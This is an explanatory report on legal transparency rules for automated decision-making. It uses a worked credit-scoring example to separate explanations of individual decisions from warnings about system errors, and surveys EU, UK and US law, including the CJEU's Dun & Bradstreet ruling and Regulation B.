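# Explaining AI decisions and warning about AI failures: what transparency rules demand

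## Two kinds of information about a decision-making system

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use software to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A program may score a loan application, rank job candidates, flag a benefit claim as possible fraud, or estimate from a scan how likely a patient is to have cancer. A bad result can leave someone without credit, work or a home, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded with transparency rules, which require disclosing information about the system.

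Some rules require organisations to disclose why a system reached a particular result, such as turning a person down. Others require them to disclose the kinds of people or circumstances for which the system tends to get things wrong. Having one kind of information does not guarantee having most of the other, even for a system simple enough to work out on paper. It is easy to assume otherwise because both are called transparency, and often both are called explanation.

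### Providers, deployers, users and affected persons

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, defines two of the four roles in this subject. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, a *provider* is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body using such a system "under its authority", other than for private purposes. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring program is a provider, and the bank that scores applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a program for itself is both, since the Act counts supply for one's own use as putting a system into service. A company that hires outside programmers to build its system is still a provider if the system bears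 its name, because Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, reads the definition as depending on that name, regardless of who wrote the code.

The bank's loan officer is neither. Fabiano reads "authority" as the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system, so an employee who works with a program because the employer installed it is not a deployer. The Act's list of definitions has no term for that employee. This report calls anyone who works with a system's output, such as a loan officer or a doctor, a *user*. *Task 5*, a chapter on staff training from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls such people "implementers". The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* uses "users" both for people who operate a system and for people affected by it.

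The *affected person* is the person the decision is about. The Act mentions affected persons in its definition of AI literacy but does not define them. Someone who is denied a loan may never use the software or know that it exists, but has more at stake in the result than anyone who uses it.

Information about a system mostly passes down this line. The provider knows how it built and tested the program, and passes on what the deployer needs in the *instructions for use*. *Article 3* of the Act, as amended in 2026, still defines these as the information given to the deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. The deployer trains its users and, as Fabiano points out, the deployer, not the provider, has to answer when an affected person exercises the Act's right to an explanation.

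### Why the makers may not know

The provider's knowledge is limited too. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and can point to the line that produced a refusal. A learned model instead comes from a training procedure that takes examples with known answers, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and gradually adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until its outputs fit those examples. Nobody picks the individual numbers, and a large model can have billions of them. The makers could print them all and still be unable to say what the model responds to, because no single number stands for a reason.

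Developers admit this about the biggest models, the general-purpose ones that write text and code. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "you're sort of growing" such a model. The same article reported that every leading AI company now has a team working out what its own models are doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why such models behave as they do.

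A model that scores loans is usually much smaller, and some would fit on an index card. The applicant may still not know how the model works, simply because the bank keeps it secret. The bank may have a reason for doing so. *Transparency and Accountability* describes designers' worry that people will game a system they understand, for example by keeping money in an account only while the balance affects their credit score.

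A model can be opaque because it is large or because it is secret. Even if it is small and anyone can read it, people may still not know where it goes wrong.

### A refused loan

An invented bank scores its applicants on three *features*, a feature being one input to a model:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of the credit limit in use

The years of credit history are the years for which lenders have records of the person's borrowing. The percentage in use is the share of their credit limit, on cards and similar credit, that they have already drawn. The bank lends to applicants who score 400 or more and refuses the rest.

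One applicant has an income of 40 thousand a year and three years of credit history, and she is using 70 percent of her credit limit. Her score is 300 + 160 + 30 − 140 = 350. She is 50 points short, so the bank refuses the loan.

Suppose a software firm chose the weights 4, 10 and −2 by fitting them to records of old loans. The firm is the provider, the bank the deployer, the loan officer the user and the applicant the affected person. The formula is a learned model like the others, but small enough that anyone can calculate its results by hand. Suppose the firm has also compared old scores with what borrowers later did, and found that the scores are often wrong for people with short credit histories, including anyone with a three-year history.

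Two statements about the system are true. The first is that the applicant's score fell below 400 mainly because she uses so much of her credit limit, which took off 140 points and was the only item that lowered her score. The second is that scores for people with short credit histories are often wrong.

### Explanation and warning

The statement about the credit limit is an *explanation*, an account of why a system produced its output in a particular case. The statement about short histories is a *warning*, which describes the conditions under which a system's outputs are more likely to be wrong, biased or harmful. The two differ in at least five ways.

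| | Explanation | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One output, here the score of 350 and the refusal | The system, across many cases |
| Time | After the output exists | Before anyone relies on an output |
| Usual addressee | The affected person | The deployer and its users |
| True if | It matches what the model did | It matches the errors that people observe |
| Action it permits | Changing one's situation, or challenging the decision | Checking the output, overruling it, or not using the system |

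The most important difference between the two is what makes them true. An explanation that matches what the model did is *faithful*. Suppose the bank's letter to the applicant blames late payments. Even if she did pay late and late payers are bad risks, the letter is unfaithful, because the formula has no term for late payments. A letter can also be faithful to a foolish decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore distinguishes "decision accuracy", whether a system got a case right, from "explanation accuracy", whether the account of how it got there is correct. The report also notes that explanation accuracy can conflict with ease of understanding. "You use too much of your credit limit" is clear, and faithful as far as it goes, but it leaves out two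 of the three features.

A warning about a model's errors has to match what happens outside the model. The bank makes an error when it refuses someone who would have repaid, or lends to someone who then doesn't. To find these errors, someone has to track borrowers and compare their scores with whether they repaid, because even a short formula doesn't contain that information. This is difficult for applicants the bank refused, since they never had the chance to repay.

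The two kinds of information also let different people act. With an explanation, the applicant can look for *recourse*, meaning a change she can make to get a better decision next time, such as paying down a card. She can also try *contestation*, which means challenging the past decision as wrong, say because the 70 percent belongs to somebody else's account. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists the same two purposes, changing behaviour and challenging a decision, for information about the reasons behind a result.

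A warning about short credit histories is almost useless for recourse, because an applicant can't quickly acquire five more years of records. It is useful to people who still have a decision to make. The loan officer can examine files with short histories more closely, ask for rent receipts, or overrule the score, and the bank can choose not to use the program for such applicants. The warning should help prevent *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Much of the literature calls this automation bias.

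Explanations and warnings also differ in timing and audience, but less strictly. An explanation of a refusal must by definition come after the refusal, but a warning can also come late. If the software firm discovers the trouble with short histories after a year of lending, its statement is still a warning for next year's applicants and a reason for the bank to reopen last year's files. The ICO includes auditors and staff who have to relay a decision among the audiences for an explanation. An applicant who got hold of the warning could also use it to point out that she belongs to the group whose scores are often wrong. But instructions for use go from provider to deployer, and their definition does not require that she receive them.

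### Neither follows from the other

A bank can supply either kind of information without the other, or it can supply both. Suppose it writes to an applicant with a short credit history that heavy use of her credit limit brought her score under 400, and it also warns loan officers in their handbook that scores for short histories are often wrong. The applicant can then work on using less of her credit limit, and the loan officer knows to recheck her file.

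Without the note in the handbook, the letter would be just as true. The applicant would pay down her card and apply again, but nobody at the bank would ask whether the first score was reliable.

With the note restored and the letter dropped, the officer asks for more evidence and may overrule the score. If the refusal stands, the applicant is told in one line that the bank is unable to lend, and she has to guess whether the reason was her income, her card or something she has never heard of.

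With neither kind of information, the officer trusts the number and the applicant gets only the one line. Something similar happens in recruitment. *Transparency and Accountability* mentions several reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding many applicants for their own vacancies. The managers had no warning about the tool, and the applicants presumably got no reasons from it.

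All this shows only that an organisation can hand over one thing and keep back the other. A stronger claim also holds: a person who has one of them cannot work out the other from it. Some notation helps. Let *x* be an applicant's data, *f* the bank's rule, *f(x)* the decision it produces, and *y* the decision that would have been right, which is to lend if the person would repay and to refuse if not. An explanation is a claim about *f* and *x*. A warning about a group of applicants *C* is a claim that

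P( *f(x)* ≠ *y* | *x* in *C* ) > P( *f(x)* ≠ *y* )

or in words, that wrong decisions are more frequent within *C* than among applicants in general. (A warning about bias would compare two groups with each other, by their error rates or their refusal rates.) The warning depends on *y*. The explanation does not mention it.

The same formula could give the same applicant a score of 350 in two different towns. In the first, people with short credit histories repay about as reliably as everyone else with the same score. In the second, a large employer has brought in workers from abroad who have been repaying loans for twenty years in a country whose records the bank does not see. The explanation for the applicant's refusal would be word for word the same in both towns, but the warning about short histories would be true only in the second.

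The same warning can also apply to applicants who were refused for different reasons. A man with an income of 10 thousand, three years of history and none of his credit limit in use scores 300 + 40 + 30 − 0 = 370, and the bank refuses him too. The warning about short histories applies to him just as it does to her, but the reason for his refusal is his low income, not his use of credit, since he uses none.

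An explanation and a warning can mention the same feature and still give different information. The explanation "Your short credit history kept your score down" describes how the feature affected the score. The warning "Scores for people with short credit histories are often wrong" describes how reliable the score is, without indicating whether the history raised it, lowered it or hardly affected it. A reader given the explanation could easily conclude that the bank has good reason to distrust short histories, which is nearly the opposite of the warning.

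In practice, one kind of information can still lead to the other. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, advises organisations to track what happens when people ask for a human to review a decision. If reviewers regularly change the result, something may be wrong with the system. Explanations prompt people to challenge decisions, and a pattern among the successful challenges can become a warning. But that warning depends on the reviewers' verdicts, which are new evidence about *y* that the explanations did not contain.

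### Disclosures that are hard to place

The simplest thing an organisation can disclose is that it uses AI. *Transparency and Accountability* separates knowing that a model exists from knowing how it works, which seems right. A notice such as "We assess applications with the help of AI" neither explains a refusal nor warns of errors, because it is compatible with any reason for the refusal and any pattern of errors. Such a notice can still matter to people. The chapter describes a 2015 study of Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami, in which 62 percent did not know that the site was choosing which posts to show them. Participants had often assumed that posts were missing because friends wanted to exclude them. They were surprised and angry to find out, but when the researchers followed up later, satisfaction with the site had not changed and people felt more in control. The loan applicant also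 needs the notice, because she has no reason to ask about a system she doesn't know exists.

A *model card* is a short document that a provider publishes alongside a model, typically covering its intended use, training data, test results and known limits. It cannot contain an explanation of the refusal, because the provider wrote it before the applicant applied. It can contain warnings, such as "Less accurate for applicants with short credit histories". A description of the training data is not a warning. A single figure for overall accuracy is a borderline case, because the loan officer can learn from it to expect some errors, but not when to be more careful. It is better to think of that figure as a baseline, and of a warning as identifying where accuracy departs from it.

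Users do seem to want such warnings. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study of what radiologists would need to know to trust a system that reads images for cancer prognosis. The radiologists wanted warnings. They asked, "What is difficult for the AI to know? Where is it too sensitive?" and whether it leaned a certain way compared with colleagues. They also asked how the system compared with human experts, what data it had learned from, what it was looking for in an image, and whether it had information that they lacked. A good model card might answer most of these questions, but an explanation of a single prediction would not.

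A confidence score for a single case is harder to classify. Suppose the program prints "refuse, 80 percent sure" next to an application. Like an explanation, the score is about one applicant and arrives with the decision. But it doesn't include a reason, and inspecting the model's arithmetic would not establish that the 80 is correct. It is correct if about 80 in every 100 decisions marked "80 percent sure" turn out right, which can only be established from errors over many cases. The score therefore belongs with warnings. The system issues it afresh with each decision, and extra care is needed when the number is low.

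Phillips and colleagues include a similar principle, "knowledge limits", which says that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. In their example, a bird-classifying program that receives a picture of an apple should report that it finds no bird. They list this as one of four principles of *explainable* AI, a typical example of how the vocabulary conflates the two kinds of information.

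A number is misleading when it looks like a measure of confidence but isn't based on observed errors. The applicant's score is 50 points below the cutoff, and a bank might well present such a wide gap as near-certainty. But for people whose histories the formula scores wrongly, a wide gap is little evidence that the decision is correct.

The last example is a disclosure that the model uses a protected trait, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Unlike a confidence score, which concerns one case and is checked against observed errors, this disclosure concerns the whole system and is checked against the contents of the model. If the bank's formula had a fourth term, for age, and the bank announced this on its website, the applicant would not learn whether age affected her own result. The loan officer would not learn whether scores for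 the young or the old are wrong more often, and it is quite possible that the extra term makes them more accurate for both. Leaving age out would not guarantee fair treatment either, because other inputs can stand in for it; the ICO tells designers to watch for such "hidden proxies". The announcement is a description of the model. Explaining a decision would also require finding out whether age mattered in that case, and warning about failures would require finding out for whom the scores go wrong. If the bank published the loan formula itself, that too would be a description.

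A warning states conditions under which to take more care than usual, and it can be about bias or harm as well as error. Where the law forbids any use of the trait, one could therefore argue that using it is itself the harm and that disclosing its use is a warning. But if every decision the system produces is unlawful for the same reason, there are no such conditions to state, and the bank should switch the system off.

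### The UK regulator's division

The ICO divides this information differently in its guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (Hackston, 2021) dates the guidance to May 2020. The guidance gives advice on good practice and is not a statutory code (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*). It now carries a notice that all of it is under review following a change in UK data law in 2025 (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*).

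The guidance has six types of explanation and splits each in two. A process-based explanation demonstrates that the organisation followed good governance in designing and using the system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision. In outline, the ICO fills in the scheme like this:

| Type | Process-based part | Outcome-based part |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation made sure that it could explain results | Why the inputs led to this result |
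| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and answers for the system | How to get a human review |
| Data | Where the training data came from, and what checks they went through | Which data went into this decision |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and results of fairness tests | How the system treated similar people |
| Safety and performance | How the organisation measured accuracy, and the overall figure | Test results and their uncertainty, shown with the decision |
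| Impact | How the organisation considered effects on people and society | What the decision means for this person |

Outcome-based information concerns a single decision and process-based information concerns the system at large, but this division only partly matches the one between explanation and warning. The outcome-based part of the rationale type is an explanation in the strict sense, and the outcome-based part of the data type supplies a piece of one. One item under fairness also qualifies as explanation, because it is a claim about what the model does with a particular case. The ICO suggests showing whether someone with similar characteristics but of another ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision.

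The second reading fails because process-based material is about the organisation's conduct. The bank could truthfully describe its data checks, its steps against bias and its overall accuracy at length without ever mentioning short credit histories. Fairness test results could reveal a weakness, but the ICO asks for them to show that the chosen measures work. Its stated aim for the whole exercise is "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects, and the purposes it lists for these types of explanation include trust and reassurance. A warning gives people grounds for doubt, so it would be odd if a scheme built for justification had a natural place for one.

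The warnings the scheme does contain are mostly about errors across many cases, although, like the confidence score, they are given alongside a single decision. The outcome-based part of the safety type includes the model's error figures and a clear representation of how uncertain its results are. The ICO concedes there that an organisation may not be able to guarantee accuracy for each individual.

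The chapter on training staff covers a system's limits most fully. The ICO wants users to learn that results rest on "population-level correlations" and do not refer to the individual's actual circumstances, that measures of error can conflict, and that people tend to rely on a system too much or dismiss it out of distrust. Much of this is general education about statistics, so a loan officer could complete the course without learning that this formula is weak on short histories, unless the provider had told the trainer and the trainer passed it on.

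The ICO's newer draft guidance separates an explanation of a decision from a description of the model more clearly than the 2020 scheme does. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft, updated in March 2026, that will inform a statutory code. The ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the final guidance as forthcoming that November. Under the draft, an organisation should provide "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and repeating the privacy notice's general account of how the system reaches decisions is not enough. For a loan, according to the ICO, a person might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Warnings again go to staff, as the people who review contested decisions should have training in the system's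 limitations and risks, including bias. A bank that followed the draft would tell the refused applicant that her credit use counted against her, but whether anyone treated her three years of history as a reason to doubt the score would depend on the reviewer.

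## What the law requires to be explained after an adverse decision

Whether the refused applicant can demand reasons, and from whom, depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the bank automated. The European Union has overlapping requirements in its data protection rules, the AI Act and a new consumer credit directive. In the United States, a decades-old rule requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Colorado and California are adding duties for automated decisions from January 2027.

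### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data (the bank, in the loan example).

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example the law gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: a bank may decide this way if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The bank can't avoid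 these rules by having an employee approve every score without examining it, because guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be more than "a token review".

Article 15(1)(h) gives a person the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

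None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the law's preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years over whether that was enough to create a legal right. As *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recounts, Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the GDPR establishes a right to explanation, and Wachter and colleagues disagreed the same year. In their view, a recital only helps courts interpret ambiguous wording, and Article 22's list of minimum safeguards is not ambiguous. They accepted a weaker right to be informed of how the system functions.

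Under the weaker right, the loan applicant would have received a description of the scoring program, perhaps in a privacy notice she accepted before applying, but no explanation of her own refusal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still held that there is "no general right to an explanation under the GDPR", though it accepted that some explanation requirements may apply to algorithms that significantly affect people.

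### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled most of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

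CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the information she had been given did not enable her to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the firm had done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing new.

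CK sued again, this time over enforcement, so the Administrative Court in Vienna had to work out exactly what the firm should hand over. It appointed an expert, who put these items on a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the formula assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance the limits of an age band

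The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check whether the firm had really used that rule. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over ten euros a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges reasoned that the information is meant to help a person give her view on an automated decision and contest it, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced for her. However complex the processing, the controller has to explain concisely and in plain language the procedure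 and principles "actually applied" to her data, and she must be able to understand which of her data the decision used.

The expert's formula does not pass this test on its own. In paragraph 59, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot meet the duty merely by providing a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The bank's formula has only three terms, and a letter that set it out with the applicant's own numbers might well pass, since the judges objected to unintelligibility.

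Paragraph 62 suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could instead accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have scored 400 and received the loan if she had been using 45 percent of her credit limit instead of 70. A changed version of the input for which the system would have decided differently is called a *counterfactual*. The judges left the national court to decide whether such an explanation is sufficient, and they didn't say how many of the possible changes a controller has to mention.

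Under the judgment, a controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must hand the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person gets to see. The judges also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

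CK therefore has no automatic right to see other people's scores, and she may never be able to check the explanation herself. The explanation must still describe the calculation "actually applied", so a plausible account of a different one is not enough. The judges added that if Dun & Bradstreet's real profiling differed from the version with "equal weighting", the firm has to explain how the real result came about. A person who suspects that an explanation is false has to rely on a regulator or judge with access to the system.

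The judgment doesn't require firms to say how often such scores are wrong, or for whom, so a firm could comply fully even if its scores were wrong for half the people it rates.

National courts have begun to apply these principles. Rijo mentions that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered Schufa, the country's best-known credit bureau, to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

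### What an explanation might look like in a letter

The Dutch data protection authority has made the most detailed attempt to turn the judgment into instructions, in draft guidelines published in April 2026. At the time of a workshop in May, announced in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority planned to publish its guidance later in the year.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two layers of explanation. Organisations should always offer a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the kinds of data they may use and how much each factor counts overall. On request, they should also give a specific explanation of the data used in the decision, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and how the data relate to the outcome. The organisation normally has a month to reply.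 In complex cases it can take up to two more months if it gives notice of the delay within the first month, as PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports.

The draft also includes two sample letters. In the bad one, the lender tells a loan applicant that it rejected her because she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the good one, the lender names the requested loan amount as the factor with the most significant impact. The authority wants organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", following an Amsterdam court that found such words too unclear.

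These demands are easy to meet for a three-term formula but become hard to meet as models grow. According to PPC Land, the draft cites a study that found no available technique could explain a complex model's decision completely enough for the person to control it. The authority concludes that before an organisation deploys one of the most opaque models, it must establish whether it will be able to explain the decisions at all. Read strictly, the right to an explanation would then keep some models out of automated decisions, which goes further than the Court of Justice needed to go in CK's case.

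An explanation can reveal discrimination as well as wrong figures. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish case in which a lender automatically rejected a man's loan application. When he asked why, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He found this out only because he asked, and people who don't know their rights seldom do. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in the same month as the draft, nearly two in five did not know that they could demand human intervention.

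### When a score is already a decision

Suppose the bank had bought the score of 350 from a credit bureau instead of running the program itself. The bureau could claim that it only supplied a score and decided nothing. The bank could say that a loan officer made the decision and that it did not know how the bureau calculated the score, which would leave the applicant with no one to ask for an explanation.

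The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about Schufa. As Rijo summarises the ruling, a score that one company produces can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord using it "draws strongly" on it. The company that produced the score then falls under Article 22 and must provide the explanation, as Dun & Bradstreet had to. The software firm in the loan example, however, sold the bank a program and never handled the applicant's data, so the duty stays with the bank.

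It isn't always clear when a decision "draws strongly" on a score. If a loan officer refuses nearly everyone who scores under 400, the score probably determines the outcome. An officer who regularly asks for rent receipts and overrules the program is more plausibly making the decision herself. The more weight her judgement carries, the weaker the applicant's right to an explanation under these GDPR provisions. That is odd, because the applicant may still have been refused because of the score.

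In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would expressly allow a controller to decide by automated means alone even when a human could make the decision.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under these rules has less to do with explanations than its size suggests. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine on Uber. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, puts it at 824,990,000 euros. The case began when a French human rights group complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had, without any human involvement, suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking needless detours, and permanently removed some for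 low customer ratings.

Uber is contesting the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent removals, that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

The authority's main objection was that no person took the decisions, but it also found that Uber had not informed drivers adequately. PPC Land takes this to mean that merely telling drivers their account has been deactivated does not count as information about the logic involved. A post on Kaamel's company blog, *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), cites a report by the news service MLex that the authority considered Uber's reasons insufficient for drivers to understand or challenge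 the decision. But the authority's announcement did not specify what Uber should have written, and PPC Land found no breakdown of the fine between the two violations. The case is therefore good evidence that regulators will punish automation without human review, but weak evidence for any particular standard of explanation.

Kaamel points to a separate EU directive on platform work that sets a clearer rule. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give its reasons. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

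### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation fills much of the gap left by the GDPR. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that makes a decision about her "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The decision doesn't have to be fully automatic, so the right applies even if a loan officer consulted the system's score and then refused the loan himself. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the impact harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

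The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes programs that assess people's creditworthiness but not programs that detect financial fraud. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The scope of the second item is uncertain. A bank could say only that the main element of its decision was a score of 350, which would be true but almost useless to the applicant. A court that followed the reasoning in CK's case would probably require the bank to explain what went into the score, but the bank could reply that Article 86 covers the elements of the *decision*, not the workings of the score.

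Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. If the program alone decided, the applicant would rely on the GDPR. She would rely on Article 86 if an officer decided with the program's help, unless the new consumer credit rules already give her the same right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the date for Article 86 did not change. For the systems in Annex III, the EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Some summaries mistakenly describe everything about high-risk systems as postponed.

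Those sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so the most likely reading is that Article 86 is in force but will have little practical effect until Article 6 applies in December 2027.

Someone refused a loan this winter would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone, although there is a respectable argument that it already applies. Annex III explicitly names credit scoring, and the annex was not postponed. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but a bank doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it refused someone a loan. However, the text of Annex III describes it as a list of the systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", and Article 6 also exempts some of the listed systems, so it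 is hard to see how a court could apply the list without the article.

Even after December 2027 there may be a large gap, because the amended Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit by the cut-off date can go on selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A scoring program from 2026 could remain in use for years on those terms. The grace period concerns the Act's application to operators, a category that includes deployers, so the bank may owe no explanation under Article 86 until somebody redesigns the program. The GDPR has no such exception, and its rules do not depend on whether the program counts as AI.

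### The consumer credit directive and its "risks"

A more specific rule now covers consumer loans. Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. When a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

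The word "involves" covers both a loan officer who consults a score and a program that decides alone, so an applicant doesn't have to prove how heavily the bank relied on the score.

The explanation has to cover the "logic and risks" of the automated processing, as well as its significance and its effects on the decision. "Logic" and "significance" are familiar from the GDPR, but "risks" is an addition that could bring a warning into a document for the affected person. Read broadly, it would require the bank to tell the applicant that scores for people with short credit histories are often wrong, since that is surely a risk of the processing. On a narrow reading, the bank would only need to include one standard sentence saying that automated assessments can contain mistakes.

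The broad reading fits the purpose better. The right to an explanation accompanies the right to a review, and a consumer who knows of a specific weakness in the score can raise it with the reviewer. But the directive does not mention error rates or groups of borrowers, and lenders will probably prefer the standard sentence. National lawmakers may not notice a difference either. A paper on a proposed rule for Dutch financial firms, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service, also uses the phrase "clear and comprehensible explanation" and describes the rule as equivalent in substance to Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. If courts treat the directive the same way, the extra word will not change what lenders must explain.

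### Specific reasons under American credit law

Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to any refusal, whether a program or a person made it. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

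The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Regulation B expressly bars it from telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards, an answer that Article 86 may permit. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary therefore requires the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, as the Court of Justice does in different words.

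In other respects the American duty is lighter. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The lender also doesn't have to tell her what score she would have needed or what change would have raised her score to that level.

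The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons from a score. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The choice can change which reasons the lender gives. If people who only just pass tend to use almost as much of their credit limit as a refused applicant does, but have much longer credit histories, the first method would make her short history the principal reason, even though her credit use was the only item that took points off.

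In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, issued circulars on how the regulation applies to algorithms. The first stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from the duty to explain adverse decisions. The second warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on a sample form when the real reason was something else. The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed an official interpretation, but that duty is in the regulation itself, which remains in force and has no exception for complex models.

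### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189 extends the explanation requirement beyond credit. From January 2027, anyone who gets an adverse outcome from an automated system must receive an explanation within 30 days. Much of the law covers what developers must tell deployers, which is a form of warning.

California's privacy regulator took an approach closer to the GDPR's. Its rules on automated decision-making technology received final approval in September 2025 and apply from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and lending, when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. If the person asks, the business must tell her what it used the technology for, how the technology processed her information to reach an output about her, and what the outcome was. The business may withhold trade secrets, and the rules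 have no procedure like the European one for submitting them to a judge first.

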